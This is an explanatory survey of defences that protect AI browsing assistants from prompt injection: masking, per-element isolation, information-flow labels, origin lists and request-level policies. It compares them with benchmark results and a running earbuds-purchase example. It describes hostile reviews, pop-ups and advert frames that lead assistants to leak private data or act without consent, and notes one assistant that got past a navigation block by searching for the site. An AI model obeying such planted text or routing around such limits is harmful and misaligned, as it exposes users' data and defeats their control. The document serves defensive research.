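In the main test, an assistant running on GPT-5.4-mini encountered three kinds of deceptive pop-up. An attack counted as successful if the assistant interacted with the pop-up. Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Task completion under attack rose from 4.5% to 23.0%, while completion with no attack fell from 29.9% to 26.6%. In a smaller test on 20 tasks, versions of the attacks adapted to the defence succeeded in 65% to 100% of cases without Prismata and in none with it.

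Pop-ups are a fairly easy case, because shopping tasks rarely need them and Prismata can remove them. A hostile review is harder, since the assistant has to read it. Villa and colleagues tested attacks in ordinary page content only with WASP, in a small test where just one of 42 attempts succeeded even without the defence. The results therefore provide little evidence of how often a hostile review could get the assistant to misuse the controls that remain.

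On the earbuds page, those controls include the basket button and probably the payment form. If Prismata has correctly labelled the controls for resetting a password and replying to a comment, the hostile review can't make the assistant use them, but it can still persuade the assistant to buy the £79 pair. If the checkout includes a delivery address, Prismata may also have to leave that field enabled.

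Villa and colleagues compared the labels with an expert's on 20 pages. For all six models tested, the expert would also have allowed more than 93% of the elements the model's labels left available. The most cautious model reached 98.7%, but it also withheld about 17% of the elements the expert would have allowed. The extra model calls raised the cost by 47%, even though Prismata reused earlier labels wherever it could.

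### Deciding about one element at a time

Iqbal's system, INTACT, lets a model read untrusted text but keeps each piece separate. As the earbuds page loads, INTACT records which script created or changed each element. If an advertiser's script writes a "Buy now" button into the shop's page, INTACT attributes the button to the advertiser. Chrome's assistant, which hides frames that come from unrelated origins, would treat the same button as the shop's own. INTACT also records what each element can do under HTML's rules. For example, a link can open a page, but clicking a paragraph does nothing.

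To plan a task, INTACT splits the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and a model picks the best chunk for doing the task. The model then processes the elements in that chunk one by one. Its input for each call is the user's request, one element, and a short log of the actions chosen so far. The log leaves out the text of the other elements. The model outputs whether the task needs this element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option.

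The harness attaches each decision to the element the model was processing. It blocks any action the element doesn't support and requires the user's confirmation before any action on content a third party wrote.

Suppose the hostile review contains an instruction for the assistant to post the user's address in a reply. When the model reads the review, it can only propose an action on the review itself, which the harness rejects because the review is a paragraph. When the model reaches the reply button, it can't see the review, so it only decides whether buying earbuds requires a reply.

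This isolation has a serious drawback for shoppers. Iqbal acknowledges that the planner can't compare values across elements, because it never sees two of them together. It can add a named pair of earbuds to the basket but can't pick the cheapest or best-rated pair from a list.

Iqbal tested INTACT on saved copies of 1,091 real pages, each with one planted attack. The model was told to follow any planted instruction, so the test measured what a model that always complied could do. For comparison, Iqbal also had the same model plan from the whole page at once. The table gives the share of attacks that produced an action in the plan. The rates for each kind of attack are calculated from Iqbal's results.

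| What the attack requested | Planner that sees the whole page | INTACT |
|---|---|---|
| An action on someone else's element, such as clicking one of the site's links | 74.1% | 1.5% |
| An action on the attacker's own element, such as typing private data into a form field | 72.0% | 24.2% |
| All attacks | 73.1% | 12.8% |

Isolation works well when the attacker needs the assistant to use another element, but less well when the attacker's own element looks like part of the task. In most of the attacks that got through, the model proposed clicking a "Continue" button the attacker had added. It never copied the private data the attacker wanted, whereas the whole-page planner did so in 63% of those attacks.

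INTACT would ask the user before carrying out any of the actions counted in the 12.8%, so whether they caused harm would depend on her answers. When there was no attack, it would have asked her at least once in 112 of the 1,091 tasks. About half of those questions concerned cookie and consent dialogs run by outside companies, and 22 arose because the site kept some of its own content at a different address.

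Iqbal's estimate that 3.7% of tasks are disrupted is less certain than the attack results. A model judged the plans without anyone carrying them out. It found only the whole-page plan suitable for 40 tasks, and only INTACT's plan suitable for ten others. It couldn't judge about a third of each planner's plans, often because success depended on a later page. It rated 10.0% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the whole-page planner's. For shopping tasks that depend on comparing products, the share of disrupted tasks would probably be much larger than 3.7%.

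INTACT also took a median of 83 seconds to plan a task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the whole-page planner. Iqbal estimates that running more of the calls in parallel would cut the time to about 12.5 seconds. The cost roughly doubled, an increase of about a quarter of a cent.

### Who counts as a stranger

Untrusted Content Masking and Prismata treat the hostile review as untrusted because a customer wrote it. But INTACT treats it as the shop's own content, because it came from the shop's server and no outside script created it. If the shop allows links in reviews, INTACT could follow one without asking the user.

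The advertiser's "Buy now" button causes the opposite problem. INTACT records that an outside script wrote it, but the other two designs may treat it as the shop's unless the owner has labelled it or its surroundings reveal its source. Iqbal argues that a site owner can't label all such content, because outside scripts change pages while people use them. The objection is sound, but INTACT's records miss the reviews and comments in which attackers can most easily plant text. A harness could combine INTACT's records with labels for users' posts, though none of the three papers tests this.

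| | Untrusted Content Masking | Prismata | INTACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | The site's owner, or a model that sees the page's structure without its text | A model that reads each element's ancestors | Software that records which script wrote each element |
| What the acting model sees of a review | A placeholder and typed answers | The full text, if the task needs it | The full text, but only while deciding about the review itself |
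| View of the page | Screenshot | Text | Text |
| What strangers' text cannot do if the labels are right | Reach the acting model as sentences | Make the assistant use controls outside the task | Choose an action on another element, or get an action on an outside party's element without the user's consent |

Masking covers images as well as text, because the harness hides the whole region before taking the screenshot. Prismata and INTACT would lose much of their protection if the harness also gave the acting model an unfiltered screenshot.

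All three designs depend on the shop being honest, so none protects against counterfeit shops. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using masking on a list of trusted sites and relying on filters elsewhere. That seems reasonable for well-known shops, but it gives the user the least protection on the sites where she is most likely to need it.

Labelling untrusted regions for masking would take site owners little work. On the three real sites that Nikolić and colleagues labelled by hand, 15 to 30 rules per site covered all the untrusted regions. When a model had to infer the labels, it missed none of the kinds of untrusted element on Reddit, about 7% of them on Booking and 11% on GitLab. The researchers also told the model not to mask scores that the site calculates, so the assistant would still see an average rating that fake reviews had raised.

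### When one label is wrong

With masking, a stranger's text that is wrongly labelled as trusted reaches a model that sees the whole page and can use any control on it. Nikolić and colleagues tested this by leaving the hostile GitLab text unmasked. The attack success rate rose from 0% to 6%, close to the 8% for an assistant with only a warning in its prompt. The sample is too small to separate those two rates, but masking clearly no longer guaranteed protection, and whether an attack succeeded depended on the model's own resistance.

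Prismata applies the stricter of its two checks, which gives it some protection against its own errors. If the task check wrongly permits the reply button, the authorship check can still disable it because it is inside the reviews. Mistakes caused by hostile text also stay local, since the text can influence only the labels of elements beneath it. But Villa and colleagues acknowledge that a high average accuracy could hide one wrong label on an important control. If both checks left the account settings enabled, the assistant could read a hostile review and then change the user's password.

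If INTACT labels an element wrongly, the user is no longer asked about it, but the isolation remains. An advertiser's text still could not choose an action on the shop's basket button, but the advertiser's own "Continue" button would become more dangerous. When Iqbal placed such elements directly in a site's page, the planner proposed an action on them in about 44% of attacks. If INTACT had labelled them as the site's own, the harness would have carried out those actions without asking, provided the elements supported them.

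INTACT correctly attributed all 24 of Iqbal's constructed test cases. When it can't identify the script responsible for an element, it treats the element as untrusted. But the recording software runs alongside the page's own scripts, so a hostile script could tamper with it. Iqbal recommends moving the software into the browser itself.

Isolation also has small gaps that don't depend on labels. INTACT's model reads whole chunks when it chooses where to work, so an attacker can draw it to the wrong part of the page. The log of earlier actions can also affect later decisions. Iqbal expects both gaps to cause failed tasks rather than harmful actions. The guarantee covers planning only on a single page, so it doesn't rule out an attack that develops over several pages, such as WebTrap.

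None of these guarantees requires a model to recognise an attack, which is their main advantage over filters. For tasks that need the full text of a review, Nikolić and colleagues suggest letting the assistant ask to see a masked review in full. The harness would reveal the review but prevent the assistant from leaving the page. If the task needed more than that, the assistant would have to ask the user. They did not test this proposal.

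## Tracking where data came from before allowing an action

An assistant looking for the best-reviewed earbuds has to read reviews written by strangers, and that text may influence anything it does afterward. With information-flow control, the harness tracks this influence by attaching labels to each piece of data, carrying them along as the assistant combines or rewrites the data, and checking them before each action. Dorothy Denning worked out the underlying mathematics for ordinary software in 1976.

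### Labels for writers and readers

An integrity label records who could have written a piece of data, and a confidentiality label records who may read it. On the earbuds page, the price is trusted and a review is untrusted, and anyone may read both. The saved card is trusted, but only the user and the shop may read it.

When the assistant combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter value of each label. If I is the integrity label and R the set of permitted readers, then

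(I₁, R₁) ⊔ (I₂, R₂) = (I₁ ⊔ I₂, R₁ ∩ R₂),

where I₁ ⊔ I₂ is "untrusted" if either part is untrusted. A note that quotes a review and the card number is therefore untrusted, and only the user and the shop may read it. Some systems record the possible writers as a set too. That set grows as data combine, while the set of readers shrinks.

Nobody can say exactly which parts of its input a language model used to produce a sentence. The cautious solution is to give each output the combined label of everything in the model's context. Once the assistant reads one online review, everything it writes afterwards is labeled untrusted, even if the review is honest and the assistant ignored it.

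### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) addressed this problem in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* by delaying when the model reads such data. Their system, FIDES, works with tools such as email and calendars, and was the direct predecessor of the browser design described below. When a tool returns text whose label is stricter than the context's, the harness stores the text as a variable and shows the model only the variable's name, as in Willison's two-model design. The model can pass the variable to another tool, have a quarantined model process it, or inspect it. Inspecting it adds the text to the context, which then takes on the text's label.

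FIDES then enforces two rules. A consequential action may go ahead only if the decision to take it came from trusted data, and data may leave only through a channel whose readers are all entitled to see it.

FIDES can also consider how much information an answer could contain. A yes or no from a quarantined model contains one bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction, so a developer may let it influence an action. This is reasonable for checking whether an email contains a meeting request. It is riskier for choosing earbuds, because one false "yes" to "is the £79 pair better reviewed?" is enough to change the purchase.

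The guarantee covers data that the assistant copies or derives, but not what an outsider can infer from its behaviour. If a private email determines which of two websites the assistant opens, the owner of that site may learn something about the email even though the assistant sent none of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any visible action after the assistant had read private data.

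On AgentDojo's simulated office and banking tasks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary assistant running on GPT-4o. With its rules off, FIDES let through 21, and no attack succeeded once the rules were on. The rules alone made the ordinary assistant much less useful. Without attacks, it completed 37.5% of banking tasks, down from 98.8%, and 20.0% of Slack messaging tasks, down from 93.3%. Under the same rules, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks and 47.6% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks that were no longer completed required the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions, which is what the rules are meant to prevent.

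### Completion at a fixed number of approvals

These figures count a task as failed if a rule blocks any necessary action, although the assistant could ask the user instead. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, proposed a measure that allows for this. For a chosen number of approvals k,

TCR@k = tasks completed with at most k approvals ÷ all tasks.

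TCR@0 is the share of tasks the assistant finishes without asking the user for approval. An assistant that asks before every consequential action may have a high completion rate but a very low TCR@0. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, such an assistant scored 24.3% on TCR@0. One that asked only when the labels required it scored 35.5%, and FIDES scored 50.1%.

Kolluri and colleagues raised it further, to 59.1%, by telling the model about the labels and rules so that it could plan around them. Their assistant, Prudentia, has to justify reading untrusted text before it does so. It can also ask the user to endorse a document, which makes the document trusted. If an email contains ten errands, the user can answer one question to endorse the email instead of ten to approve each errand. But she then has to vouch for everything in the email, including anything she overlooked.

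On WASP's forum and GitLab tasks, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attack succeeded. These tasks were easy for it because the user only wanted to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which required reading what strangers had written.

### SOPGuard labels data by origin

FIDES relies on tools whose results come with information about their source, such as the sender of an email, but a web page comes with little beyond its origin. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that uses this origin to label whatever the assistant reads. When the assistant produces something new, such as a summary, SOPGuard asks the model which earlier pieces it used and labels the new text with all their origins. Before the assistant types text into a page, the harness compares the text's origins with the page's own, and if any of them differs, it asks the user.

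Wang and colleagues also built a test, SOPBench, to measure how often assistants move data between sites without permission. They made imitation pages for ten kinds of site that hold private data, such as banks, email and pharmacies, and for five sites where the data might end up: X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In the main test, the assistant first did a harmless task involving private data, then another task on a second site, which contained a planted instruction to write that data into the page. A run counted as a violation only if the assistant wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted.

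The table gives rounded averages over the 50 pairs of sites, calculated from Wang and colleagues' results for handwritten attacks.

| Assistant | Model | Average violation rate | Runs per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | GPT-5.4 | 94% | 100 |
| VisualWebArena | GPT-5.4 | 70% | 100 |
| BrowserOS | GPT-5.4 | 57% | 100 |
| Perplexity Comet | GPT-5.4 | 64% | 3 |
| Perplexity Comet | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% | 3 |
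| Perplexity Comet | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 3 |
| ChatGPT Atlas | GPT-5.5 | 66% | 3 |

With three runs per pair, the differences between the commercial products are too small to support firm conclusions. The type of page had a larger effect: BrowserOS with GPT-5.4 leaked data in 98% of runs on Google Forms pages and 20% on Reddit pages. An attacker can write an entire form, and people expect forms to ask for personal details, so the planted request probably looked like part of the task. Attacks that an AI model refined over repeated attempts generally worked more often.

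Assistants also leaked data when there was no attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded an email, insurance or airline page inside another site's page, then asked BrowserOS to write a summary of everything it could see into a text box. It copied private data from the embedded page in every run, with all three models tested. It never copied private data between the two sites when it visited them one after the other without a planted instruction.

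Adding SOPGuard to BrowserOS reduced the violation rate to 0.00 in both kinds of test. Task completion did not measurably change, and running time rose by 2.07% to 5.79%. But Wang and colleagues count any transfer the user approves as authorised, so the zero means that no data crossed between sites without the user being asked. The rate does not measure whether the user would have answered correctly.

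SOPGuard's protection also depends partly on the model correctly identifying where its own text came from. GPT-5.4 and o3 did this well, scoring at least 0.955 out of 1 for overlap with the correct set of origins, even after reading pages from ten sites. GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate. The more cautious method of labelling each text with every site visited so far scored poorly and would have caused many needless questions. An attacker can exploit the reliance on the model by planting text that misleads it into reporting that it used nothing from other sites. Such attacks raised the violation rate only slightly.

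### SPIDES labels the elements of a page

Tracking data by origin can't separate a shop's price from a customer's review, because both come from the shop's site. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) describes a design that applies FIDES's approach to individual page elements and doesn't rely on the model to track anything.

In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of origins whose operators she trusts, and the design assumes that she has accounts only on those. Operators on the list add two attributes to their HTML, one for integrity and one for permitted readers. An element without these attributes inherits them from the nearest labelled element that contains it. If there is none, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public. It treats everything from an origin outside the list as untrusted and public, whatever attributes the operator has added.

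The assistant works from the accessibility tree. The software that produces the tree often merges neighbouring elements into one line, which could give a review the shop's label. Zverev and colleagues therefore modified the software to track the label for each stretch of text.

The context starts out trusted and public. Before the assistant sees a page, the harness hides any element that would make the context's label stricter. It therefore hides an element labelled (I, R) if

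(the context is trusted and I is untrusted) or (R excludes someone in the context's set of readers).

On the earbuds page, the assistant sees the name and price as text, but numbered variables replace the review and the saved card. It can send a variable to a quarantined model, whose answer comes back as a new variable. It can also inspect a variable, but the context then takes on that variable's label. Inspecting the card leaves the context trusted but limits its readers to the user and the shop. Inspecting the review makes the context untrusted for the rest of the task.

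### Which actions need which rule

SPIDES checks actions against two rules. The trusted-action rule holds if the context and everything the assistant puts into the action are trusted. The permitted-flow rule holds if the site receiving the data is allowed to read both the context and the action's contents.

The harness can't predict what a click will do, because the page's scripts and the site's server determine the result. Zverev and colleagues therefore judge an action by the site where it takes place. SPIDES treats any click on a trusted site as consequential because it might use the user's account.

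| Browser tool | On a trusted site | On any other site |
|---|---|---|
| Read the page, wait, list open tabs, read the browser's logs | Always allowed | Always allowed |
| Open an address, go back, click, press a key, answer a dialog, submit text | Trusted action | Either rule |
| Type without submitting, fill in a form, choose from a menu | Either rule | Either rule |
| Run code in the page | Blocked | Blocked |

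If an action fails its rule, the harness asks the user. "Either rule" means that private data may go to a site that isn't a permitted reader if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision, on the reasoning that such a transfer was the user's idea, or at least not an attacker's. This is looser than SOPGuard in one respect. If the assistant misunderstood a harmless page and typed the card number into the wrong site, SOPGuard should ask first, but SPIDES would allow it.

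### Buying earbuds before and after a review

Suppose the user names the exact earbuds she wants, at a shop on her list. The assistant can find the product, add it to the basket and pay with the saved card without reading any reviews. If she asks for the best-reviewed pair instead, it may read some reviews first. The table applies the rules to both cases.

| Action | No review read | Review read |
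|---|---|---|
| Click "add to basket" | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Choose a delivery option from a menu | Allowed | Allowed |
| Click through to the checkout | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Click "pay" | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Click "post" to publish a reply containing her address | Allowed | Asks the user |
| Type her card number into another site | Allowed | Asks the user |

The context never becomes trusted again during the task, so a single honest review leads to at least three questions in an ordinary purchase. Comparing prices at a second trusted shop would add another question, because opening its page also requires a trusted context. SPIDES asks about each action and has no equivalent of Prudentia's endorsement.

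The assistant can sometimes avoid this by having the quarantined model compare the reviews, then passing the answer to the user without reading it. If she then names the pair she wants, the decision is hers and the assistant's context is still trusted.

Untrusted Content Masking does not restrict what the assistant does with the typed answers it receives about reviews, so a false rating can lead directly to a purchase. Under SPIDES, an inspected rating taints the context just as a paragraph of text does.

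### MicroNet

To compare these defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed set of 28 linked websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a search engine and a social network. They put 16 of the sites on the user's trusted list and labelled those sites' elements by hand. MicroNet has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require moving data between sites, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are meant to trigger an unauthorised action and half to leak private data. The attacker may run a whole site, post on a trusted one, or control an advert frame. The planted text is an instruction in 50 attacks and false data in the other six.

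If a planted instruction reaches the main model, the test software replaces the model's choice with the actions the attacker wants, so only the harness can prevent harm. The result therefore doesn't depend on the attacker finding wording that works. Zverev and colleagues couldn't do this for the six false-data attacks because they couldn't specify in advance how the false data might influence the assistant. Those attacks are a weaker test because the software kept the models' own answers.

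Zverev and colleagues ran every test five times with each of five models: the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The table gives the range across models. The attack success rate is the average share of the 56 attack scenarios that succeeded.

| Defence | Attack success rate | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57–96% | 58–91% |
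| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58–93% |
| Untrusted Content Masking | 4.6–6.8% | 43–68% |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

All of masking's failures came from the six false-data attacks, which succeeded 43% to 63% of the time. Its overall failure rate looks low mainly because the test includes so few of these attacks. The earbuds user is more likely to encounter a false review than a sophisticated planted instruction, so the 43% to 63% rate matters more for her than the overall rate.

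SPIDES completed more tasks than masking with every model, largely because its quarantined model can return whole sentences and the assistant can inspect text when it has to. Compared with an assistant with no defence, its completion rate was about five percentage points lower with GPT-5.6 Sol, about nine points higher with Claude Opus 5.5, and about the same with Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's safety classifiers had blocked some documents containing login details or phishing messages, and hiding the private ones from the main model avoided some of these blocks. Each task cost an estimated $0.37 to $1.42, roughly double the cost without a defence.

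Zverev and colleagues also tested a version of masking in which the quarantined model returns free text that stays hidden from the assistant. This version stopped every attack too, and never asked the user anything. But the assistant could not act on the hidden information, and it completed fewer tasks than SPIDES with each of the five models. Inspection and the resulting approvals therefore make SPIDES more useful, but the same protection is possible without them.

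### A leak that stays on one site

SOPGuard did badly on MicroNet mostly because it checks only data moving between sites. In one attack, a private message on a social network tells the assistant to copy the user's recovery email address into her public profile. Both belong to the same origin, so SOPGuard never prompted the user, and the leak succeeded in all 25 runs.

SPIDES stopped it in all 25, but only because publishing the profile takes a click on "Save changes". SPIDES labels readers by site, so it can't specify that the user may see her recovery address but other members of the network may not. The permitted-flow rule therefore lets the assistant type the address into the profile. The trusted-action rule prevents the leak by forbidding the click once the message has tainted the context. On a site that saves changes as the user types, the leak would probably succeed. Zverev and colleagues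 assume that typing alone doesn't save changes, and acknowledge that their labels can miss some leaks within a site.

SOPGuard also prompts the user when nothing is wrong. In one ordinary task, the assistant has to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine by typing the product's name into another site to find its usual price. SOPGuard prompted the user about this in all 25 runs, 33 times in total. SPIDES did so in only four of 25 runs, nine times in total.

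Overall, SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task and SOPGuard needed 0.22, but the lower number isn't an advantage if SOPGuard failed to request approval for most of the dangerous actions. For a fair comparison, Zverev and colleagues required every defence to request approval whenever it couldn't otherwise provide SPIDES's guarantees, then measured how many tasks each defence completed within a given limit on approvals. With every model, SPIDES completed more tasks than SOPGuard or masking at any limit up to eight approvals.

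The average of 1.84 may be too low for shopping. Only 15 of the 56 tasks required the assistant to base an action on hidden data, and all 15 used what the researchers call the "negative" version of that data. The right decision in those tasks was therefore probably to do nothing, as when a user wants to buy only if a discount is genuine and it isn't. An assistant that reads reviews and then completes a purchase would have to ask more often.

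### Will site operators write the labels?

SPIDES's guarantees hold only if the labels are correct, and only the site's operator knows everything needed to write them. An outsider can often recognise a review, but may not know which parts of an account page the site shares with other companies. Labelling seems manageable, as it was for masking, because a shop produces all its review sections from the same template. Labelling finished pages one at a time would be much slower. The expert who checked Prismata's labels for Villa and Tan took about an hour per page.

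Zverev and colleagues argue that operators already provide something similar through accessibility information, such as the labels screen readers use to announce what a form field is for. This information is often poor. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility organisation, ran automated checks on the home pages of the million most popular websites and found failures on 94.8% of them. Just over a third of form fields lacked a proper label. Shopping sites averaged 71 errors per page, compared with 51 overall. Pages that used ARIA, a set of attributes that help screen readers, had about twice as many errors as pages without it, although they also tended to be more complex. The overall average rose to 56.1 errors per page in WebAIM's 2026 survey.

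Security settings show a similar pattern. A site's operator can write a content security policy, which lists the scripts a browser may run on a page. Report URI (2026), a web security company, found that the number of sites with such a policy had more than doubled since 2022. But 46.8% of the policies included a setting that allows scripts written directly into the page, which weakens the policy's protection.

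Mistakes of this kind would matter more for SPIDES because it treats unlabelled content on a trusted site as the site's own words. If a trusted shop forgets to label its reviews, a hostile review enters a context that still counts as trusted, and the assistant can act on it without asking. A default of "untrusted" would be safer, but the assistant would then have to ask before nearly every click on an unlabelled site. Prismata shows that software can infer who wrote most elements without the operator's help, though not who may read them. Zverev and colleagues warn that automatic labelling could introduce its own errors.

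Outsiders can also influence data that is correctly labeled as trusted. An operator might reasonably mark the average star rating as trusted, although false reviews can raise it. In the FIDES tests, a user asked the assistant to change her password if it found a suspicious payment. The payment's description was untrusted and hidden from the assistant, but its amount counted as trusted, even though the sender chooses it. The assistant judged a large payment suspicious from the amount alone and changed the password without breaking any rule.

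### The trusted list

With SPIDES, keeping the trusted list short can make a user less safe. Suppose she leaves off a shop where she has an account and a saved card. SPIDES treats the shop as a site where she has no account, so it classifies the card details as public and a click on "buy" as an ordinary transfer of data. After reading a review that contains malicious instructions, the assistant could press "buy" without asking, because nothing in its context appears to be private. The list therefore has to include every site where she is logged in. Adding a dishonest site is also dangerous, since its operator could then label an attack as trusted.

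Zverev and colleagues suggest starting from public databases of reputable sites. These would help with well-known shops but can't show where a particular user has accounts. A harness could detect when she logs in somewhere and offer to add the site, but doing this reliably is hard because one login can cover several sites and browsers may share login cookies between related addresses.

If the list is right, SPIDES gives some protection against counterfeit shops, unlike the masking and isolation designs. A fake Walmart isn't on the list, so all its text is untrusted. Suppose the user has stored her card details in a document that only the real shop may read. Once the assistant has read the fake shop's page, it must ask her before typing the details there. This doesn't work if she types the card number into her request, because SPIDES treats the whole request as public.

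### An approver who is always right

The 0% attack success rate also assumes an ideal user. The test software approved every request in ordinary tasks and, during attacks, refused any request the attacker had influenced. For false-data attacks, it used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge whether the attacker's text had affected the proposed action, and refused if so.

A shopper doesn't have that information. If the assistant has chosen the £79 earbuds because of a false review, she sees a request to add earbuds within her budget to the basket, which is what she asked for. SPIDES guarantees that she sees the request, but the wrong purchase still goes through if she approves it. A planted instruction to publish her address is easier to refuse, since it has nothing to do with what she asked for.

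Kolluri and colleagues suggest using the labels to improve the question. The harness has a record showing that the choice rests on untrusted text and which page the text came from, and the attacker can't alter that record. The harness could show her that the assistant chose the £79 pair after reading customer reviews, and which reviews those were. They leave the design of such a question to future work.

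## Limiting where the assistant can go and what a link can carry

SOPGuard and SPIDES let the assistant visit almost any site and ask the user when data might end up in the wrong place. A harness can avoid some of those questions by limiting which sites the assistant can reach and which requests it can send. If the assistant buying earbuds can't open the user's email, a hostile review can't make it copy her messages, and the harness doesn't need to ask her about it.

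### Seven products and the boundary between sites

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) of the University of Washington tested how seven products treat the boundary between sites. They put test pages on two domains and tried each product by hand in January and February 2026. They assumed that some planted instructions will always get past the model, and looked at what the rest of the product would do to contain them.

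Much of the study concerns frames, which are areas of a page that show a second page, often from a different origin. Many adverts are displayed this way. When the origins differ, the same-origin policy stops scripts in either page from reading the other, but an assistant may read both and copy text from one to the other.

In the basic attack, the user visits the attacker's page, which contains a frame from a site that holds her private data, and asks the assistant to summarize the page. A planted instruction makes the assistant include the frame's content and enter the summary into a form that automatically submits to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out this attack on ChatGPT Atlas in agent mode. They also did the reverse, using a hostile frame to take content from the page around it.

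The second version is more worrying because plenty of shops show adverts in frames, whereas many sites with private data block other sites from framing them, or the browser withholds their login cookies there. A hostile advert beside the earbuds could obtain the user's name and delivery address this way.

The table shows what each product did in the tests.

| Product | Read a frame from another origin | Read a tab from another origin | Typed into a page when the user asked | Typed when the page's text asked |
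|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, agent mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude in Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| Copilot in Edge | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo | No | With permission | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

Gemini, Claude and Comet could each read another origin's frame and type into the page, so they met the preconditions for the attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tried only simple planted instructions on them, and none worked, so the study can't show how often such attacks would succeed. OpenAI declined their report on Atlas because it lacked what OpenAI considered a complete planted-instruction attack. The study does show that in four of the seven products, the separation between sites was only as strong as the model's resistance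 to planted instructions.

Atlas in agent mode and Claude could do more than the attack required. Both could read passwords that the page displayed as dots. Claude could also run its own code in any page or frame, which is why Roesner and Kohlbrenner particularly caution users against it. The three most restricted products couldn't type, so they couldn't have put the earbuds in the basket either.

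Some assistants also carry information between sites through their memory of earlier chats. Roesner and Kohlbrenner describe a user who visits a fake bank site that lists a false phone number. The assistant may recognise the site as fake but later give her that number when she asks how to contact her bank. The attacker doesn't need to plant an instruction for this to happen, and limiting which sites the assistant may visit doesn't remove what is already in its memory.

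Roesner and Kohlbrenner recommend that users avoid these browsers until developers find better designs. Trail of Bits recommends that developers extend the same-origin policy to the assistant itself, and Google has announced a design for Chrome that partly does this.

### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

Google calls the design Agent Origin Sets. As Parker describes it, Chrome keeps two lists of origins for each task. The assistant can read content from origins on the first list, and can both read and act on those on the second. The design works in these steps:

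1. The model that plans the task proposes an origin it wants to use.
2. A separate gate decides whether that origin is relevant to the user's task. The gate sees no page content, so a planted instruction can't reach it directly.
3. If the gate agrees, Chrome adds the origin to one of the lists.
4. Chrome withholds everything else from the model, including frames from unlisted origins within a page it can otherwise read.
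5. If the assistant or the page itself tries to move to a new origin, a version of Google's User Alignment Critic, a model that vets proposed actions, checks the move first.
6. If the model wrote the new address itself, Chrome also requires it to be a known public address.

For the earbuds purchase, the shop would be on the second list and the manufacturer's site might be on the first. The user's email would be on neither, so the assistant couldn't open it even if a hostile review led it to try. Chrome would also prevent the second attack on Atlas, because it would never show the model an advert in a frame from an unrelated company.

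But a review has the same origin as the shop, so the model still reads it and can still post the user's address in a reply. The lists also allow data to move from any readable origin to any writable one. If the user asks for the earbuds a friend recommended by email, the user's email becomes readable while the shop is writable, and a hostile review could get the assistant to publish part of an email on the shop's site. SPIDES would ask the user first.

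The gate can block useful sites or allow harmful ones. If it rejects an independent review site as irrelevant, the assistant can't use that site to check a suspicious rating. Roesner and Kohlbrenner question how the gate determines relevance and how well it would withstand an attacker. The gate receives no page content, but a model that reads pages supplies the origins it evaluates, and an attacker could choose a site name that sounds relevant to shopping.

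Google first built only part of this design. When Parker described it in December 2025, Chrome tracked the writable origins but had no separate list of readable ones. Google released the feature in late January 2026, around the time of the University of Washington tests, in which Gemini read frames from another origin.

Google's progress since then is less clear. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Summary from Chrome Security* (Bawa, 2026) reported that Google was adjusting its protections after seeing how people used the assistant. In August, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) said that Google was limiting the assistant to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task", but did not mention a separate list of readable origins.

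Chromium (2025), the open-source project on which Google builds Chrome, checks moves between origins by default and enforces a blocklist that Google can update. Extra confirmation for origins that are new to the task is off by default, as is the screenshot method that can hide other sites' frames. For each task, Chromium keeps a single list of origins the assistant may visit without further confirmation, plus a list of sensitive sites the user has already approved. The information attached to a task mentions only writable origins.

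These defaults suggest that the readable list was still missing when Google wrote the code. They don't show what Chrome does in late 2026, because the code changes often, Google can change such settings remotely, and its servers may run their own checks.

### Checking requests instead of clicks

Agent Origin Sets treat each site as a whole, so an assistant that may press the shop's basket button may also press the buttons in the shop's account settings. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proposed limiting individual actions.

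The first policy blocked the assistant from opening a particular site with its navigation tool, but the assistant searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. Rules about clicks are no easier to write, since the same click can do many different things.

ceLLMate instead checks HTTP requests, the messages a browser sends to a site's server. The assistant may reach Amazon's checkout in many ways, but placing an order always sends the same kind of request. ceLLMate recognises it with an agent site map, a file that lists a site's security-relevant requests and gives the meaning of each, such as "view basket" or "place order". The file can also specify where on the page to find a value such as the order total. The site's developers, or an outside party the user trusts, then write rules that allow an action, forbid it, or allow it under a condition.

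When the user gives the assistant a task, a model works out which sites the task requires and picks the smallest set of rules that would let the assistant finish. The model receives only the user's request and the rules' descriptions and, like Prismata's policy model, no page content. The user reviews the selection, and a browser extension then enforces it until they change it.

If she asks for earbuds under £80 at a named shop, the rules would probably let the assistant view products, change the basket and place an order of up to £80. Meng and colleagues point out that this would still allow several orders just under the limit, so ceLLMate can also limit the number of orders. If a hostile review contains an instruction to change her password, the assistant may try to obey, but the extension blocks the request.

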